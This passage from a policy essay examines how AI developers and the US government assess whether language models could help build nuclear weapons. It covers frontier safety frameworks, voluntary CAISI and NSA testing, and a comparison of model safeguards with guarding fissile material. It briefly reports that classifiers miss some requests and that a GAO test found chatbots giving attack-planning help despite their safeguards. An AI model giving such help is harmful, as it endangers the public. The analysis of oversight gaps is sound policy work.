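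Khlaaf's objection is a strong argument against treating the 96.2% as proof that Claude is safe, but a weaker one for doing without the classifier, since a filter that catches most careless plotters is still worth having. Other safeguards have the same limitation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that four widely used chatbots could provide usable help for an attack despite their safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Neither of the GAO's scenarios was nuclear.

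### How developers rank nuclear risk

OpenAI used to rate each major model for nuclear risk, but it stopped treating this as one of its main categories on 15 April 2025, seven weeks after it published the GPT-4.5 results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets out which dangers the company measures before a release, now has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a research category, which means OpenAI studies them but does not test every major model for them. This probably explains why the company's later system cards have no nuclear rating.

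OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger meets five criteria. It must be plausible, meaning somebody can describe how AI would lead to the harm, and measurable with tests. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning the same people could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

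A nuclear explosion in a city would be severe and irremediable. OpenAI does not apply the criteria to nuclear weapons one by one, but its reasons suggest which ones it had in mind. It says that basic design information is public, but that the knowledge needed to make a working weapon is extensive and classified. It also says that fissile material and specialised equipment are physical barriers, and that nobody can fully study weapon development outside a classified setting. The physical barriers make the danger less plausible, and it is hard to measure because of the secrecy.

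If OpenAI had found that models could not help much because material is scarce, it could reasonably spend its effort elsewhere. Difficulty in measuring a danger is not reassuring in the same way, because the danger may be large or small. Requiring that a tracked danger be measurable ensures that OpenAI can enforce its own thresholds, but it also means that a danger whose evidence is secret gets less routine attention.

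OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold in a tracked category. Because of the change, nuclear ability has no such threshold. If OpenAI learns that a model could seriously speed up a nuclear project, the framework calls for stronger safeguards and possibly further action in consultation with the US government. The company still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and tests whether they do. It also gives nuclear research priority over radiological research, because nuclear weapons could do much more harm.

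OpenAI's definition of the nuclear danger covers more than weapon design. It includes help with the "development of or access to a nuclear threat" while remaining undetected, which presumably covers help with obtaining fissile material. That scope is right if fissile material is the main barrier, but OpenAI has published no test of its models against this definition.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the 2026 document it uses to comply with frontier AI laws, returned nuclear weapons to the company's formal list of risks. The list groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, and counts a risk as serious if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. OpenAI judges the group using three tiers, but only Tiers 2 and 3 mention specific threats, all of them biological or chemical. Under this wording, a model that could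 guide a novice through a bomb design would reach neither tier. OpenAI repeats its reasons from 2025 almost word for word, and promises to keep developing its account of how nuclear misuse might happen and to consult national security officials.

Other developers have also defined the danger mostly in terms of biology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the main companies' policies as of March 2025. Anthropic and Google both judged a model by whether it could help non-experts obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google also considered help to experts, but the scenarios dealt only with biological attacks. Anthropic's system cards from the summer of 2026 have thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

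A company may still work to prevent nuclear misuse without setting a threshold for it. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was hiring analysts to prevent its models from helping with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The leading companies also have a joint programme on nuclear and radiological misuse, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. The Forum publishes material from the programme only after expert review, because a paper on the subject could provide dangerous information or draw attention to a dangerous idea. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the companies are doing enough.

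### What governments ask for

In an October 2024 US national security memorandum, President Biden asked the NNSA to test AI models for nuclear risks. The agency had already been testing Claude for six months. Such a memorandum gives instructions to government agencies and does not oblige companies to hand over their models.

Testing has remained voluntary under President Trump. The main body arranging it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to new models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, when the centre had another name. Developers often provide versions with fewer safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

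These agreements remove some obstacles to properly testing whether AI models can help with nuclear weapons. They allow testing in classified settings with experts from several agencies (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Neither Edwards nor Reuters reports that any dealt with nuclear weapons, and if some did, the results would probably be secret.

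A month later, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is mostly about hacking. It tells agencies to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency separate from the NNSA, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

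A model that was outstanding at weapon physics but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for this review. It is also unclear how many companies have joined. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, should check the standards. A test of models' nuclear weapons knowledge would be even harder for outsiders to check, because the law keeps even the correct answers secret. An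 independent assessor with security clearances could at least confirm that the test was fair. Publishing the results would be harder, because if the government announced every reassuring result and no others, people could infer which models were worth trying.

The European Union and California rely more on disclosure. OpenAI says its governance framework serves as the account of catastrophic risks required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and as the public summary of its safety policy under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company must also report some serious safety incidents. Because of these rules, OpenAI's list of risks again includes nuclear weapons. But OpenAI evidently thinks it can comply without setting a nuclear threshold or publishing a test of its models' nuclear capabilities, and regulators may disagree.

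A government can test whether a model could help with nuclear weapons if the developer cooperates, and it can make the developer explain its policies. But none of these arrangements requires a company to submit a model to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) before release. This gap matters less as long as access to fissile material remains the main barrier.

### Model safeguards or nuclear guards

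Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism gives a rough way to compare restrictions on AI with better protection of material. In his main example, AI help that raised a group's chance of turning stolen material into a working weapon from 40% to 50% would increase the ten-year risk of an attack from 29% to 35%. A perfect safeguard on every AI model would prevent that increase. Reducing the chance of getting the material from 20% to 16% would also prevent it, and would work whether the group used AI, hired a physicist or found a design in a library.

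A real safeguard would achieve less than a perfect one because a group could use an unrestricted model instead. If a downloadable model raised the 40% to 47%, and the best commercial model would raise it to 50%, restricting the commercial model would reduce the ten-year risk only from 35% to 33%. The safeguard's value depends on how far restricted models are ahead of unrestricted ones, so it shrinks whenever a developer releases a more capable model for anyone to download.

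Physical protection has a similar weakness, because a thief can look for the worst-guarded site in the world. Extra guards at a well-protected American plant might not prevent a theft elsewhere. But once a country has sent away its last HEU, nobody can steal any there, and no safeguard on a model is as permanent.

If one budget paid for both AI classifiers and the protection of weapon material, there would be a strong case for spending most of it on the material, particularly at sites where a modest sum would remove a stock or fix an obvious weakness. But AI companies pay for their own classifiers and governments pay to protect the material, so money a company saved by dropping its nuclear safeguards would not go to guarding plutonium. Adding a classifier is also comparatively cheap for a company that already monitors its service for other misuse, though every false alarm adds to the cost.

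AI safeguards and the security of nuclear material compete more directly for government experts' time and politicians' attention. Few people can judge an AI model's answers about weapons, and some of them could be working on the security of material instead. A government that promoted its chatbot safeguards while its nuclear regulator lost independence would have its priorities wrong.

Guards cannot stop a government from using its own fissile material. Governments can also avoid restrictions on AI design help most easily, although the restrictions would seem most valuable against them. A state can hire physicists and run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no company's classifier is screening requests. Inspectors who can account for the state's uranium would give other governments a more dependable warning.
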